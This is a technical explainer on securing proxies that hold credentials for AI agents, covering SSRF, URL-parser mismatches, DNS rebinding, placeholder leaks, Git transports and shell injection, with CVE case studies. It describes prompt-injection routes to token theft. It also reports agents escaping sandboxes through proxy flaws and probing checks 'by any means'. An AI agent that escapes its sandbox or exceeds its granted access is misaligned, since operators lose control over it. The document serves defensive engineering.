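# Input validation and output discipline in proxies that stand between AI agents and privileged resources

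## What an agent-facing proxy does and what it must defend against

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools to run commands, call web services, and read and write files. Much of this work needs a credential, a secret that proves identity or grants access, such as a password, an API key or a token. An agent-facing proxy ("the proxy") is a program outside the agent's environment that holds the credentials so that the agent doesn't have to. The agent sends a request, and the proxy checks it, carries it out with access the agent lacks, and returns the result. The upstream is the service, program or file store that the proxy contacts for the agent.

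Anthropic recommends this arrangement in its deployment guide for the coding agent Claude Code and lists four benefits. The agent never sees the credential, the proxy can log every request, and the credentials sit in one secure place instead of in every agent's environment. The proxy can also enforce an allowlist, a list of what the operator permits, and refuse everything else. Keeping a credential out of the agent's reach depends mostly on where programs run. The allowlist is harder because someone has to write the checks correctly.

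### Why the credential stays outside

The quick way to give an agent access is to put the credential in an environment variable, a named value that the agent and other programs in the same session can read. According to Infisical's *Agent Proxy*, the documentation of a commercial product, anything in the agent's environment can end up in its context window (the text the model works from), and from there in the model provider's logs, in transcripts or even in training data. Keys also leak into shell history, log files and error reports while the agent works. Anyone who finds a key can use it from anywhere until the owner notices the leak and replaces the key.

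All of that can happen by accident, but an attacker can also cause it through prompt injection, in which text the agent reads, such as a web page or a bug report, makes it follow someone else's instructions. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) describes this danger for Agentic Workflows, a system that runs agents inside GitHub's automation service. By default, every process on such a machine can see the tokens and keys in its environment variables and configuration files. A compromised agent with a command line could search those files, along with SSH keys (files that identify a user to a remote machine) and workflow logs, then upload what it finds or encode it in a public issue or comment. Blocking unknown websites would not prevent a leak through GitHub itself, which the agent needs for its job.

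Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes the same problem in the company's own hosted service. The code that the model wrote at first ran in the same container (an isolated environment with its own files and processes) as the credentials, so an attacker could steal a token by injecting instructions that got the model to read its own environment. The attacker could then use the token to open new, unrestricted sessions. The engineers considered narrowing what each token allows, but that relies on an assumption about what the model cannot do with a narrow token, and models keep improving. They instead moved the tokens out of reach of the sandbox, the confined environment in which the agent's code runs.

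### An example: one repository and one payments API

Suppose a company wants an agent to fix bugs in its online shop. The code is in a repository on GitHub, which hosts projects kept in the version-control program Git, and customers' bug reports arrive there as issues. Some of the bugs concern payments, so the agent must also look up charges through a payments company's API, the interface other programs call. The operator sets up a proxy that holds a GitHub token and a payments key and permits three operations.

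| Operation | What the operator fixes | What the agent chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Read an issue | The repository, `acme/shop` | The issue number |
| Push work | The repository and the branch, `agent-work` | The commits (the changes to the code) |
| Read a charge | The payments API, for reading only | The charge's identifier |

Other repositories, the `main` branch and refunds are off limits to the agent, even if the two credentials give access to them. They very likely do, because operators often have to use tokens with broader permissions than the job requires.

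Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) describes the proxy that handles Git operations for the web version of Claude Code. The Git client inside the sandbox authenticates to the proxy with a custom scoped credential. The proxy verifies this credential and the contents of the Git interaction, for instance that a push goes only to the configured branch, before it attaches the real token and sends the request to GitHub.

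### Three forms of proxy

In the example each operation travels through a different form of proxy.

The agent reads a charge through an HTTP proxy, which relays ordinary web requests. It writes a request to the payments API as any program would. If the software requires a key, the agent supplies a worthless placeholder. *Building Managed Agents That Use GitHub Without Exposing Your Token* (Schmid, 2026) does this with `gh`, GitHub's command-line program, using a dummy token to satisfy its local check. A setting in the agent's environment sends the request to the proxy, which looks up the destination host in its configuration, adds the real key and forwards the request. The payments API returns the charge, and the proxy passes the reply back to the agent.

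ZenML's *Credential proxy* is a tutorial with runnable code that logs each step of a request. The agent's container logs a request with no token, the proxy logs the header it added, and a mock wiki logs an authenticated request and returns a success code. A search of the agent's environment for the wiki token finds nothing. The tutorial acknowledges that its proxy attaches the token to any call to an allowed host, "whatever the path or method". A payments proxy built that way would add the key to refund requests as well as lookups.

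Most web services use HTTPS, and a simple proxy can neither read nor alter the encrypted requests that pass through it. Anthropic's deployment guide describes a solution in which the operator installs the proxy's own certificate as trusted in the agent's environment. The proxy can then decrypt each request, inspect or change it, and encrypt it again before forwarding it. Some programs ignore the setting that sends traffic through a proxy, so the operator may have to redirect their connections at the network level.

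The agent reads an issue through an MCP server, a program that offers tools to an agent through the Model Context Protocol, a shared standard for such connections. The Model Context Protocol (2025) specification describes a message flow in which the agent's client software requests a list of the server's tools. Each tool comes with a name, a description and an input schema, which formally defines the parameters it expects. The model selects a tool, the client sends the call, and the server returns a result, which the client passes to the model. The example needs only one tool, `read_issue`, whose only parameter is the issue number. The agent cannot name a repository because the operator wrote `acme/shop` into the server. The server takes the GitHub token from its own store, fetches the issue and returns the text.

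Larger installations put a gateway in front of several such servers. GitHub's *Security Architecture* shows a filter that enables tools for reading issues, listing commits and searching code, and blocks tools that delete a repository or change a branch's protection. The Model Context Protocol (2026) specification also allows a server to return only the tools that the caller's granted scopes permit. Even when the list of tools is short, the agent still writes their arguments. A schema can require a string without ensuring that the string is safe for whatever the server does with it next. The Model Context Protocol (2025) therefore requires every server to validate all tool inputs.

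A broker can handle a `git push` by running a command-line program on the host, the machine outside the sandbox. In Airlock, one developer's open-source project, the agent runs `git push` as usual, but the `git` in its container is a small stand-in that sends the command over a local socket to a program on the host. That program checks the command against its rules and runs the real Git with the real keys.

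For `gh` there is a longer chain. lpcox, in *feat*, a feature request for GitHub's Agentic Workflows, traced the command that lists pull requests (proposed changes to the code):

1. A wrapper script in the agent's container intercepts the command and sends it to a separate container.
2. A server there compares the subcommand, the word that selects an operation within a program, with an allowlist that is read-only by default.
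3. The server starts the real `gh` with the agent's arguments.
4. A second proxy adds the token, applies a policy and writes a log entry.
5. A third proxy checks the destination domain.
6. The response travels back to the agent.

Even a harmless listing goes through three checks, each of which covers something the others do not. The server receives the command but not the web request that `gh` will make from it, and the domain check does not take subcommands into account.

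Airlock argues for brokers on the grounds that many programs do not authenticate over HTTP. Terraform and kubectl, which manage servers, read credential files, and Git can use SSH keys, so an HTTP proxy has no header to fill in. The argument applies only partly to Git, which also works over HTTPS, where a proxy can supply the token. The drawback of a broker is that the agent controls a full program with all its options. For Git alone, Airlock's built-in rules block configuration injection, hook execution and the credential subcommands. *agent-shell-tools* (2026), another open-source collection, addresses the same problem with a rule language for delegating narrow parts of command-line programs that run with the user's credentials.

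The choice of a proxy's form is partly a matter of convenience. GitHub lets operators of its workflows give an agent the same GitHub data through an MCP server or an authenticated `gh`, and prefers `gh` for performance.

### The confused deputy

All these designs share a problem that is older than AI agents. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* describes a compiler at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers; Semgrep's *Security Like It's 1977* (2026) dates the episode to 1977. The compiler kept usage statistics in a system directory, SYSX, so the operators gave it permission to write there. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. One user named the billing file, which was also in SYSX. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission to write in SYSX, and the billing records were lost.

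The compiler had the right to write to that file, but the user did not. In Hardy's analysis, the compiler had authority from two sources, its licence and its user, and could not state which one it was using for a given file. This made it a confused deputy, a program with authority that someone without that authority can direct. Hardy also points out that the code for debugging output was correct when it was written and, without any change to the code, became wrong when the operators gave the compiler more authority.

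A proxy is a deputy by design. In the example, GitHub checks that the token is valid and then performs any requested operation the token permits. GitHub cannot distinguish an operation the operator intended from one that only the agent chose, because both arrive with the same token. If that token also grants access to a second repository, only the proxy's own check keeps the agent out of it.

A proxy should treat every field of a request as untrusted input. In a web request, the fields are the scheme (the part of the address before the colon, such as `https`), host, path, method, headers and body. In a command, they are the subcommand, each option and each file name. Even a well-intentioned agent may have copied a value from an untrusted source. For example, an issue number in a tool call can come from the user's instructions or from a stranger's comment, and the proxy receives the same digits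 either way.

Hardy had a low opinion of checking names, because SYSX held other sensitive files besides the billing file and some users had legitimate reasons to write there. When he last wrote down Tymshare's conditions for opening a file, they took fourteen logical operators. He argued instead for capabilities, which are references that both identify a resource and carry the permission to use it, so that a program never combines a file name supplied by a user with its own right to open the file. Semgrep makes the same case for agents. Proxy operators can follow this advice only in part, because GitHub and payments companies accept names and tokens, and the proxy has to use them. But operators can reduce the number of names that come from the agent. If the repository is written into `read_issue`, the proxy has only the issue number to check, while an HTTP proxy that accepts a whole URL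 has far more to check.

### Where bad requests come from

Some bad requests are model errors. An agent might push to `main` because most instructions it has seen use `main`, or mistype an identifier and request another customer's charge. The proxy can normally handle these errors by refusing the request and explaining what was wrong, so the agent can correct it and try again.

Injected instructions are more dangerous because someone writes them with an aim. In the example, anyone who can open an issue in `acme/shop` can put text in front of the agent, so permission to read issues exposes the agent to injection. The resulting requests may be well formed and use only permitted operations but still do harm, for instance by copying details of a customer's charge into a commit that others can read.

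Finally, an agent may look for flaws in the proxy without any outsider's involvement, because the proxy stands between it and finishing its task. GitHub's engineers write that agents pursue their tasks "by any means" and with "a surprisingly deep toolbox of tricks". GitLab's *A sandbox is only as closed as what an AI agent can* (2026) reports that agents in an OpenAI evaluation in July 2026 reached the internet through flaws in a package proxy that their sandbox allowed them to use. Such an agent can send one variation after another, adjusting after each error message, and may get past a check within an hour even if that check catches every accidental mistake.

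Anthropic's deployment guide names only model error and prompt injection as causes of unintended actions, which is too narrow a basis for designing a proxy. A request arrives without its history, so the proxy can't apply mild checks to mistakes and strict ones to attacks. Every check has to withstand an agent that probes for weaknesses. GitHub's architecture takes this approach and assumes an adversary that may take over the agent's container entirely, make it behave arbitrarily within its privileges, and abuse legitimate channels. The architecture trusts the machine's hardware, its operating system kernel and the proxy containers, and leaves side channels, such as information leaked through timing, out of scope. The same assumptions suit the example.

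Any code in the agent's environment can call the proxy, including a script the agent has just downloaded. ZenML's proxy requires callers to present a token, but the agent can read that token, and GitHub warns against treating its API proxy as a barrier to other code in the agent's container. Verifying that a request came from the right container therefore does not establish who composed it.

### Two rules

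Two rules follow for the proxy, one for each direction of traffic.

**The proxy should refuse whatever the operator did not expect.** The operator describes the permitted request completely, and the proxy rejects anything outside that description, such as an unknown option, an extra field or an unusual spelling of a host name. Nobody has to show that the rejected request would do harm. A list of forbidden things protects only what its author thought of. At Tymshare, a check for the billing file would have left the other files in the directory unprotected.

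**The proxy should release only what the agent asked for.** An agent that reads an issue should receive only the issue. The upstream's reply may also contain headers, a command may print its configuration along with its result, and the error message from a failed request may contain the credential. Infisical promises that credentials behind its proxy cannot leak from inside the agent, but this is true only if the proxy never sends one back. The same rule applies to the proxy's own logs, because GitHub expects a prompt-injected agent to look in workflow logs, among other places.

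## Checking where a request goes and which credential it gets

When the agent in the example looks up a charge, the HTTP proxy receives a URL such as `https://api.payments.example/v1/charges/ch_42`. It must decide whether it may contact that destination and which credential, if any, to attach. It checks the destination first, because a key sent to the wrong host is exposed no matter how the proxy handles the reply.

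A proxy that skips this check, or does it badly, is open to server-side request forgery (SSRF), in which a caller makes a server send a request to a destination the caller chooses. This lets the caller use the server's network access. The machine that runs the proxy can often reach databases on the company's internal network and administration pages that accept connections only from that machine. If it is a rented cloud machine, it can also reach the metadata service, an internal address that gives programs on the machine temporary credentials for the cloud account. Many of these services require no password because their owners rely on the network to keep outsiders out.

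NIST's *CVE-2025-5276 Detail* (2025), an entry in the US government's database of software flaws, describes a flaw in mcp-markdownify-server. This MCP server fetches material and converts it to Markdown, a simple text format. An attacker's prompt could make three of its tools, for web pages, Bing searches and YouTube videos, request URLs that the attacker controlled and read the responses. Snyk, the security company that registered the flaw, rated its severity 8.2 out of 10.

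The server lacked an effective check on the destination. A short list of allowed hosts would have been enough for the Bing and YouTube tools. The web-page tool is harder to protect because it has to accept hosts that nobody listed in advance, so the server has to check network addresses as well as host names.

### The destination check in order

1. Parse the URL once, with a strict parser, and build the outgoing request from the parsed parts. If the proxy checks the parts but hands the original text to its HTTP library, the library parses the text again and may find a different host in it.

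2. Refuse any URL that contains a user name, a password, a backslash or a control character such as a line break. In `https://api.payments.example@other.example/`, everything before the `@` is a user name and the request goes to `other.example`. A line break can let the caller add headers of its own to the request. No ordinary API call needs any of these.

3. Accept only listed schemes. The scheme decides which code handles the rest of the URL, and for the payments API the list has one entry, `https`.

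4. Reduce the host name to its canonical form, the single standard spelling of equivalent inputs, and compare the whole name and the port with the allowlist. For a host name this means lower case, no final dot, and the ASCII encoding of any non-English letters. A test of how the name begins would accept `api.payments.example.other.example`, and a careless test of how it ends would accept `notpayments.example`. The port matters because a different port on the same host is usually a different service.

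5. Resolve the name, which means asking the domain name system (DNS) for its network addresses. This comes after the comparison because the lookup itself sends the name to outside servers. A proxy that looks up names before refusing them has already let the agent send a message.

6. Refuse the request if any address in the answer belongs to an internal range. A name that passed the comparison can still point to the proxy's own machine.

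7. Connect to the address that passed, without a second lookup. The proxy should also write the `Host` header from the checked name and discard the agent's version, because many sites can share one address and this header selects among them.

8. Verify the upstream's certificate. TLS, the encryption layer of HTTPS, lets a server prove that it holds a certificate for a host name. The proxy must compare the certificate with the name from step 4, since an address alone says nothing about who runs the machine.

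9. Refuse redirects, or send each new URL back to step 1. A redirect is a reply that points the client to another address, and the earlier checks covered only the first one.

Step 6 needs at least these ranges, in both versions of the internet's addressing scheme:

| Range | IPv4 | IPv6 | What the proxy would reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loopback | `127.0.0.0/8` | `::1` | Its own machine |
| Private | `10.0.0.0/8`, `172.16.0.0/12`, `192.168.0.0/16` | `fc00::/7` | The internal network |
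| Link-local | `169.254.0.0/16` | `fe80::/10` | Neighbouring machines |
| Cloud metadata | `169.254.169.254` | `fd00:ec2::254` (Amazon) | Cloud credentials |
| Unspecified | `0.0.0.0/8` | `::` | Often its own machine |

Comparing addresses as text isn't enough, because some programs accept an IPv4 address written as one large number or in octal digits, and an IPv6 address can contain an IPv4 address. The proxy should convert every address to its binary value and unpack any embedded IPv4 address before comparing it. The table is also incomplete. Microsoft's Azure cloud offers some platform services to its machines at `168.63.129.16`, which looks like an ordinary public address, and Alibaba Cloud's metadata service is in a range that internet providers share. Permitting only public addresses, then blocking the special addresses of whichever cloud the proxy runs in, is safer. If the upstream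 is internal, such as a company's own Git server, the operator can list that one address as an exception.

These address checks matter less when the allowlist is narrow. If the proxy permits only the payments company's host, that host would rarely resolve to a bad address, because an attacker does not control the company's DNS records. With a broad allowlist or none, steps 5 to 7 are the main defence.

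Wildcards quickly broaden an allowlist. Docker's *Manage credentials* documents the proxy in Docker Sandboxes, a product that runs coding agents in isolated virtual machines on a developer's computer. In the proxy's patterns, `*` matches one part of a host name and `**` matches any number of parts. Docker warns that its default list includes `*.googleapis.com`, which covers many services besides Google's AI models. One of them is Google's file storage, where anyone can open an account and receive uploads.

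Some products deliberately permit internal destinations. The sandbox for GitLab's Duo agents always allows `localhost`, `host.docker.internal` (Docker's name for the machine that runs the containers), the GitLab instance and GitLab's workflow service. The first two are useful for tests that need a local database, but they also expose every other service listening there. GitLab warns that an agent that takes over a permitted service also gains that service's connections.

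NVIDIA's OpenShell, another system for confining agents, uses narrower entries. NVIDIA's *Network Policies* shows rules that specify a host, port 443, the permitted methods and a path pattern. A rule can also specify which program may connect, which NVIDIA presents as a way to stop an agent from reaching an approved endpoint with an unapproved program. This restriction does little if the approved program is a general-purpose interpreter such as Python, because the agent can write any script for it.

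### When the checked destination is not the one contacted

Two parsers can read the same URL differently because there are two standards. RFC 3986, published in 2005, defines the internet's general URL syntax, but browsers follow the later WHATWG URL Standard. A program that follows the WHATWG standard treats a backslash in a web address as a slash, so the host name ends there. RFC 3986 does not permit backslashes, but lenient programs written for it accept them, keep reading until they reach an `@`, and take whatever follows as the host.

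Suppose the proxy's check uses a browser-style parser and its HTTP library uses a lenient one. When a URL combines the two characters, the check can parse the host as `api.payments.example` while the library parses it as an attacker's server. The proxy then approves the request, connects to the attacker's server and sends it the payments key. Testing the check alone would never reveal the fault. Step 2 removes the characters that cause this disagreement, and step 1 removes the second parse, which also protects against disagreements nobody has found yet.

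The danger grows with the number of components that parse the URL. GitHub's design for running `gh` passes a request through several components, and each one that receives a URL parses it again. The first component should therefore forward the URL it rebuilt from the checked parts and discard the one the agent sent.

DNS can cause the same mismatch without any odd characters. The owner of a domain controls what its name server answers and how long others may cache the answer. An attacker can therefore return a public address for the first lookup and an internal address for the next one a second later. This is called DNS rebinding. If the proxy resolves the name for its check and the HTTP library resolves it again to connect, the check passes and the connection goes to the internal network. The proxy can prevent this by connecting to the address it checked. It must also ignore any setting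 that would route its traffic through another proxy, which would look up the name again.

Certificate verification is a second defence against rebinding. An internal database has no certificate for the attacker's domain, so the connection fails before the proxy sends the request. Plain HTTP doesn't verify certificates, which is another reason to leave it off the list of allowed schemes.

### Redirects and other addresses from the upstream

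Most HTTP libraries follow redirects automatically, so a web-page tool that checks only the agent's original URL will fetch an internal address if a public page redirects to it. A redirect can also send the credential to another host. Many libraries drop the standard `Authorization` header when the host changes but keep custom headers such as `x-api-key`, which many services use for their keys.

For a payments API, the proxy can refuse all redirects, because looking up a charge should never need one. GitHub does use redirects, for example when a download moves to a separate file server. The proxy can then either return the redirect to the agent and run the whole check on the agent's next request, or repeat steps 1 to 8 and then follow the redirect itself. Either way, the proxy must decide again whether the new host gets a credential.

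Upstreams can also name a new destination without a redirect. A container registry, which stores packaged software, may answer a request with the address of a separate server where the client should exchange its password for a token. If the proxy followed every such instruction, a hostile registry could have the password sent to any address. Docker accepts an authentication address if it is on the registry's own host or covered by a built-in registry relationship. The operator must register any other address in advance. The address the registry returns must use HTTPS and match the registered host and path exactly, so an entry for `/jwt/auth` does not cover `/jwt/auth/`. The registered address may not contain embedded credentials, a query string or a fragment (the part after `#`).

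That rule will occasionally annoy an operator whose server adds a slash, because the proxy will refuse the request until they spend a few minutes on configuration. But that is better than guessing which spellings are equivalent, since a wrong guess could expose the password.

### MarkItDown and the file scheme

MarkItDown is a popular open-source program from Microsoft that converts documents to Markdown. Its MCP server has one tool, `convert_to_markdown`. According to the package description on Socket's *markitdown-mcp* page, the tool accepts any `http`, `https`, `file` or `data` URI (URLs are one kind of URI). The server fetches `http` and `https` documents from the network and reads `file` documents from its own disk. A `data` URI contains the document itself.

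OX Security's *MarkItDown MCP Exposes Developer Machines to File Theft* traces how the server handles a `file` URI. The code checks whether the text starts with `file:`, extracts the path and opens the file with the server's permissions. The researchers sent such a request to a running server and received the contents of a restricted file. They rated the flaw high severity and warned that any malicious program on the machine could use the server to read SSH keys, cloud credentials and source code.

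OX reported this to Microsoft on 8 December 2025. Microsoft replied that the behaviour was "working as designed" and not a vulnerability. The server runs with the privileges of the user who starts it and never raises them. Its documentation states that it has no authentication, and by default it accepts connections only from the same machine.

Microsoft's answer is convincing when the malicious program runs under the same user account, since that program could open the files itself. The answer is weaker on a shared machine, because a local-only server also accepts connections from other users' programs, which may not have permission to read those files.

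The answer also leaves out the agent. Even if the user trusts the agent and started both programs, the URI in a tool call can come from a web page that the agent has just read. This problem remains in the server's default mode, which opens no network port, because the request still comes from the expected program and only its argument is wrong. If the agent works in a sandbox and the server runs outside it, one tool call reads files that the sandbox was supposed to protect.

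MarkItDown's list of allowed schemes includes `file`. An operator who wants an agent to read web pages should put a check in front of the tool to accept only `https` addresses. If the agent also needs to convert local files, the operator should offer that as a separate tool limited to one directory. OX lists every version of the server as affected and recommends running it with limited permissions, on an isolated machine, with access only to approved directories.

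The package description recommends running the server in a container when using it with the Claude desktop program. Unless the user mounts a directory into that container, a `file` URI can reach only the container's own files. This does not restrict the other two fetching schemes, and the description mentions no limit on hosts, so the operator also has to block the container's access to internal addresses.

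### Git's own transports

The broker that runs `git push` has a similar problem, because Git accepts many kinds of address. It calls the mechanism behind each one a transport, and assigns each a default policy:

| Transport | What Git does | Default |
|---|---|---|
| `https`, `http` | Contacts a web server | Always allowed |
| `ssh` | Opens an SSH connection | Always allowed |
| `git` | Uses Git's own protocol, without encryption | Always allowed |
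| `file` | Opens a repository on the local disk | Allowed for addresses from the user |
| `ext` | Runs a program named in the address and exchanges data with it | Never allowed |
| Others | Starts a helper program with a matching name | Allowed for addresses from the user |

Git's `ext` transport lets people connect through unusual tunnels. A broker that accepted an `ext` destination would run it as a command on the host, with the operator's keys within reach. Git refuses the transport by default, but one configuration value, set on the command line or in the repository's own settings, permits it. The default therefore offers no protection if the agent can influence either one.

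The policy for `file` has a subtler weakness because it depends on whether a user typed the address or Git found it elsewhere, such as in a repository's list of submodules (other repositories that it includes). Since version 2.38.1, released in 2022, Git has refused local paths that it finds elsewhere. But a broker runs Git with arguments from the agent, and Git treats those as the user's, so the agent gets a person's permission to use local paths without anyone having decided to grant it.

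The environment variable `GIT_ALLOW_PROTOCOL` solves both problems. It lists the permitted transports, and Git refuses all others regardless of its configuration. The broker should set it to `https` (or `ssh`, if the operator uses SSH keys) each time it starts Git. The broker controls the environment of the process it starts, so the agent cannot undo this from its container.

The variable limits only the transport, so an `https` request can still go to any web server. A URL parser doesn't help much with checking the host either, because Git also accepts plain paths and a shorthand for SSH addresses that has no scheme. In the example, the operator avoids the issue by writing the address of `acme/shop` into the broker, so the agent never supplies one. Rules in Git's configuration can still rewrite that address, so the broker must not load configuration that the agent can edit. By default, Git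 also follows a redirect on its first request to a server and uses the new address from then on. Setting `http.followRedirects` to `false` prevents this.

### Attaching the credential

After the proxy approves the destination, it removes every credential the agent supplied. NVIDIA describes a router that does this, then adds the real key from its own records before forwarding the call to a model provider.

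The proxy should remove any credentials the agent puts in a request, even though the agent has no real key, because injected instructions can include a key that belongs to the attacker. If the agent sends company files to a permitted service with that key, the files arrive in the attacker's account there, and the request still passes the destination check. If a leftover value gives the request two `Authorization` headers, the proxy also cannot be sure which one the upstream will use. The removal should cover every place where the service accepts a credential, including cookies and URL parameters.

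The proxy then looks up which credential belongs to the host. Docker's proxy decides whether the request matches a declared service, which header to write and what value to put in it. Its built-in `github` service covers six host names, including `api.github.com` and `gist.github.com`. It doesn't cover GitHub's package registry at `npm.pkg.github.com`, so an operator who needs the registry must add a separate secret for that host. This is the right default because a host shouldn't receive the token just for being part of GitHub.

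A good binding also limits which agents can use a credential. Docker makes stored service secrets available to every sandbox on the machine unless the operator limits a secret to one sandbox. In the example, the bug-fixing agent needs the payments key, but another agent that edits the company's website does not.

Next, the proxy attaches the credential only to a connection with a verified certificate. Without that check, anyone who can redirect the connection can collect the credential. Varlock's *Credential proxy* documents a tool that gives the agent placeholders and replaces them with the real credentials in transit. The tool first verifies the upstream server's TLS identity against public certificate authorities, and it refuses to insert a credential over plain HTTP or for a server with a self-signed certificate. Internal services often use certificates that no public authority signed.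 The operator of such a service needs a proxy that can trust the company's own certificate authority for that host alone, and should not turn verification off.

Docker also inserts credentials only into HTTPS requests, but its proxy still forwards a plain HTTP request if the network policy permits the destination. It adds no host credential to that request and leaves in place any credential the client supplied. When sign-in tokens are being exchanged, the proxy rejects plain HTTP requests. A proxy that permits only `https` in step 3 avoids having two sets of rules.

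Finally, the proxy writes the value into the authentication header and nowhere else. A few services make this impossible. Telegram, for example, expects a bot's token inside the URL path, so the Telegram entry in NVIDIA's policy permits paths that begin with `/bot`. For such a service, the proxy should build that part of the path itself and then treat the complete URL as a secret.

### Why a proxy must not replace placeholders everywhere

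Some proxies, such as Docker's for its built-in services, overwrite a header with the real key regardless of what the agent sent, so the request needs no placeholder. Others search the request for a placeholder and replace it with the credential. This suits programs that put their key in unusual places or check its format before they start. Designers may be tempted to search the whole request so that every program works.

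Suppose the operator later allows the agent to comment on issues, and the proxy replaces the GitHub placeholder anywhere in a request to GitHub. The agent runs into an error and posts a comment with diagnostic output that includes its environment variables. One of them holds the placeholder, which looks worthless to the agent. The proxy finds the placeholder in the comment body and substitutes the real token. GitHub stores the comment, and everyone who can read the issue can now read the token. When the agent next fetches the issue, it receives the real token as ordinary text.

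Checking the destination would not prevent this, because the request went to the right host over a verified connection. It can happen by accident or through injected instructions. The underlying mistake is that the proxy treats a content field as a place for credentials. An upstream normally discards an authentication header after using it to identify the caller, but it is designed to store comment bodies, payment descriptions and file names.

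Scrubbing, which means replacing known secrets in output before release, is a poor remedy here. It acts only on replies that pass through the proxy, while other people read the comment directly on GitHub. Varlock also scrubs only small, uncompressed text replies, so an agent can avoid scrubbing by requesting a compressed reply.

For Docker's experimental custom secrets, the operator lists one or more hosts and can name the headers that may carry the secret. The proxy replaces the placeholder only in those headers and only over HTTPS. It forwards the placeholder unchanged in any other header and never searches bodies, so the diagnostic comment would contain the placeholder rather than the secret. The setup command also rejects headers that the proxy controls itself, such as `Host`.

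Even when a secret is placed in the correct header, the upstream can expose it by repeating the header in its reply, as some error pages and debugging endpoints do. Varlock advises operators to bind a secret only to hosts they trust not to return it. This is hard to judge with a wildcard binding, because nobody can vouch for every endpoint it covers.

### A binding that the proxy did not read

On 30 November 2026 Docker patched CVE-2026-136998, a flaw in Docker Sandboxes that broke the binding between a credential and its hosts. Peyton Kennedy of the security company Endor Labs, who discovered the flaw, described it the same day in the company's report *CVE-2026-136998*. The attacker writes a kit, a packaged agent configuration that a developer downloads. The kit declares which services the agent uses and which domains should receive each key.

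The Hacker News' *Docker Sandboxes Flaw Lets Malicious AI Agent Kit Updates Steal Developers' API* (2026) explains the fault. Since version 0.43.0, released on 15 September, Docker had asked developers to approve a third-party kit's use of a credential and saved each approval as a record of the service and the permitted domains. But when a request arrived, the proxy checked only whether a record existed for the service. It then sent the real key to any domain named in the kit's current version, even one the developer had not approved.

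Kennedy tested this with a dummy key. He approved a kit that named `api.anthropic.com` as its only destination, then replaced it with a version that named a test server on his own machine. The next sandbox started without a prompt, and the proxy sent the dummy key to the test server unencrypted. The approval persisted after he deleted the sandbox. The new kit could also add its server to the sandbox's network allowlist without a prompt, so the allowlist gave no further protection. The log recorded a permitted connection but not that the proxy had attached a key.

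The proxy did not check, at the time of each request, whether the destination was a domain that the developer had approved. Either blocking local addresses or requiring encryption would have stopped Kennedy's test as he ran it, because his server was local and the connection was unencrypted. A real attacker could easily get past both measures by setting up a public server with a valid certificate. The proxy can detect that such a server is the wrong one only by comparing its domain with the approved ones.

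Version 0.55.0 adds the comparison. PCQuest reports that it enforces the approved destinations for both API keys and OAuth credentials (OAuth is a sign-in system that issues tokens in place of passwords). Docker's documentation now describes a separate list for each, so approving a domain for one does not approve it for the other. If a kit requests additional domains, the developer sees a new prompt. Docker treats a record with both lists empty as missing, and such a record grants no access.

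Kennedy scored the flaw's severity 8.2 out of 10 on an older version of the standard scale, having first given it 9.3. On the current version he gives it 6.9 and Docker gives it 5.6, because they disagree on whether to count harm to the account behind the stolen key. The Hacker News knew of no attacks that used the flaw. An attacker would have needed a developer to approve the kit once, and the prompt declined by default. But thirteen built-in services shared the faulty code, and a redirected key would usually have been the one that every sandbox on the machine used.

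Even with the patch, an old approval may not cover a kit's current contents, because a kit behind a changeable reference, such as a branch or a tag, can change after approval. The domain list covers only one of the things that may change. Endor Labs therefore advises developers to review such a kit again when they reuse it, as Faisal (2026) reports in *Docker Sandboxes Flaw Let Malicious AI Agent Kits Steal Developers' API Keys*. By default, Docker also allows kits only from its own registry.

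When an agent tries to reach an unlisted host, OpenShell blocks the connection and shows the operator the host, the port and the program that made the request. An approval adds the destination to the running policy for that session only, according to NVIDIA. Such short-lived approvals lead to more prompts, and people who see many prompts tend to stop reading them. For a destination that will receive a credential, it is probably better for the proxy to check every request against a fixed record.

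### Traffic that bypasses the check

Even a perfect URL check covers only the traffic that reaches it. OSV's *CVE-2026-12039* (2026) describes an earlier flaw in the same product, Docker Sandboxes. The product applied its allowlist to HTTP and HTTPS requests, but its built-in DNS server forwarded every lookup to the host whenever the sandbox's network had an internet connection.

A DNS lookup can carry data in the name being looked up. The servers for a domain receive the lookups for every name under it, so the domain's owner can read whatever the sender put in the subdomain. A program in the sandbox could encode a file in a series of such names. The allowlist would not block this, because the program would never open an HTTP connection.

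The flaw affected versions from 0.13.0 until Docker fixed it in 0.33.0, and it received a medium score of 5.7. The credentials stayed on the host, so this route exposed source code and other data in the sandbox but not the keys. The DNS server never checked names against the allowlist. To close such a gap, it has to refuse names that are not on the list. An operator can also give the sandbox no DNS at all, because a program that uses an HTTP proxy sends the host name to the proxy, which does the lookup.

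Another entry, NIST's *CVE-2026-12539 Detail*, describes a network rule that was lost after a restart. Docker Sandboxes blocked ICMP, the protocol behind the `ping` command, when it first created a sandbox's network. After Docker's background service restarted, the product rebuilt the network from disk without the block, so the sandbox could send ICMP messages to any host. A product has to apply the same rules when it rebuilds a network as when it creates one.

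GitLab's sandbox has a comparable weakness by default. It needs certain software in the container image and permission to create isolated environments. If either is missing, GitLab says, the agent still runs, but without the network rules, and the job log shows a warning. Since version 19.6, administrators can require such a job to fail. This enforcement still depends on detecting the sandbox program inside the job, and a project that supplies its own image controls that program.

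By default, Varlock's proxy adds no secret to a request for an unlisted host but still lets it through, unless the operator selects strict mode. A program that ignores the proxy settings bypasses the proxy and gets no working secret. This setup can keep a key safe while still letting the agent send the company's customer data anywhere. To protect the data as well, the operator has to block every outgoing connection from the sandbox except the one to the proxy.

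## Checking which command and options will run

A broker runs an existing program for the agent, so it has to check a command, whereas an HTTP proxy checks a URL. When the agent in the example issues `git push origin agent-work`, the broker must determine which program will start, which subcommand it will run, and which options will change that subcommand's behavior. It must do this before the program gets the GitHub token.

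### From a command line to a list of arguments

A program on Linux or macOS receives its arguments as a list of separate strings. The shell, the program that reads typed commands, makes that list. It splits `git commit -m "Fix the cart total"` into four strings: `git`, `commit`, `-m` and `Fix the cart total`. The shell also acts on special characters. A semicolon ends one command and starts another, `>` sends output to a file, and `$(...)` runs a command and inserts its output into the line.

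If a broker pastes the agent's input into a command line and passes it to a shell, the agent can include characters that make the shell run other commands. *CVE-2025-53107 Detail*, an entry in the US National Vulnerability Database, describes this flaw in git-mcp-server, one developer's MCP server for Git. The server built command lines from unchecked parameters and ran them through a function that starts a shell. An agent that read a repository's log could follow instructions injected there and send a value that ran further commands with the server's permissions. Version 2.1.5 patched the flaw in July 2025.

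A broker should start programs without using a shell. Every common programming language has a function that starts a program from a list of strings, and this function passes a semicolon in any of those strings to the program as ordinary text.

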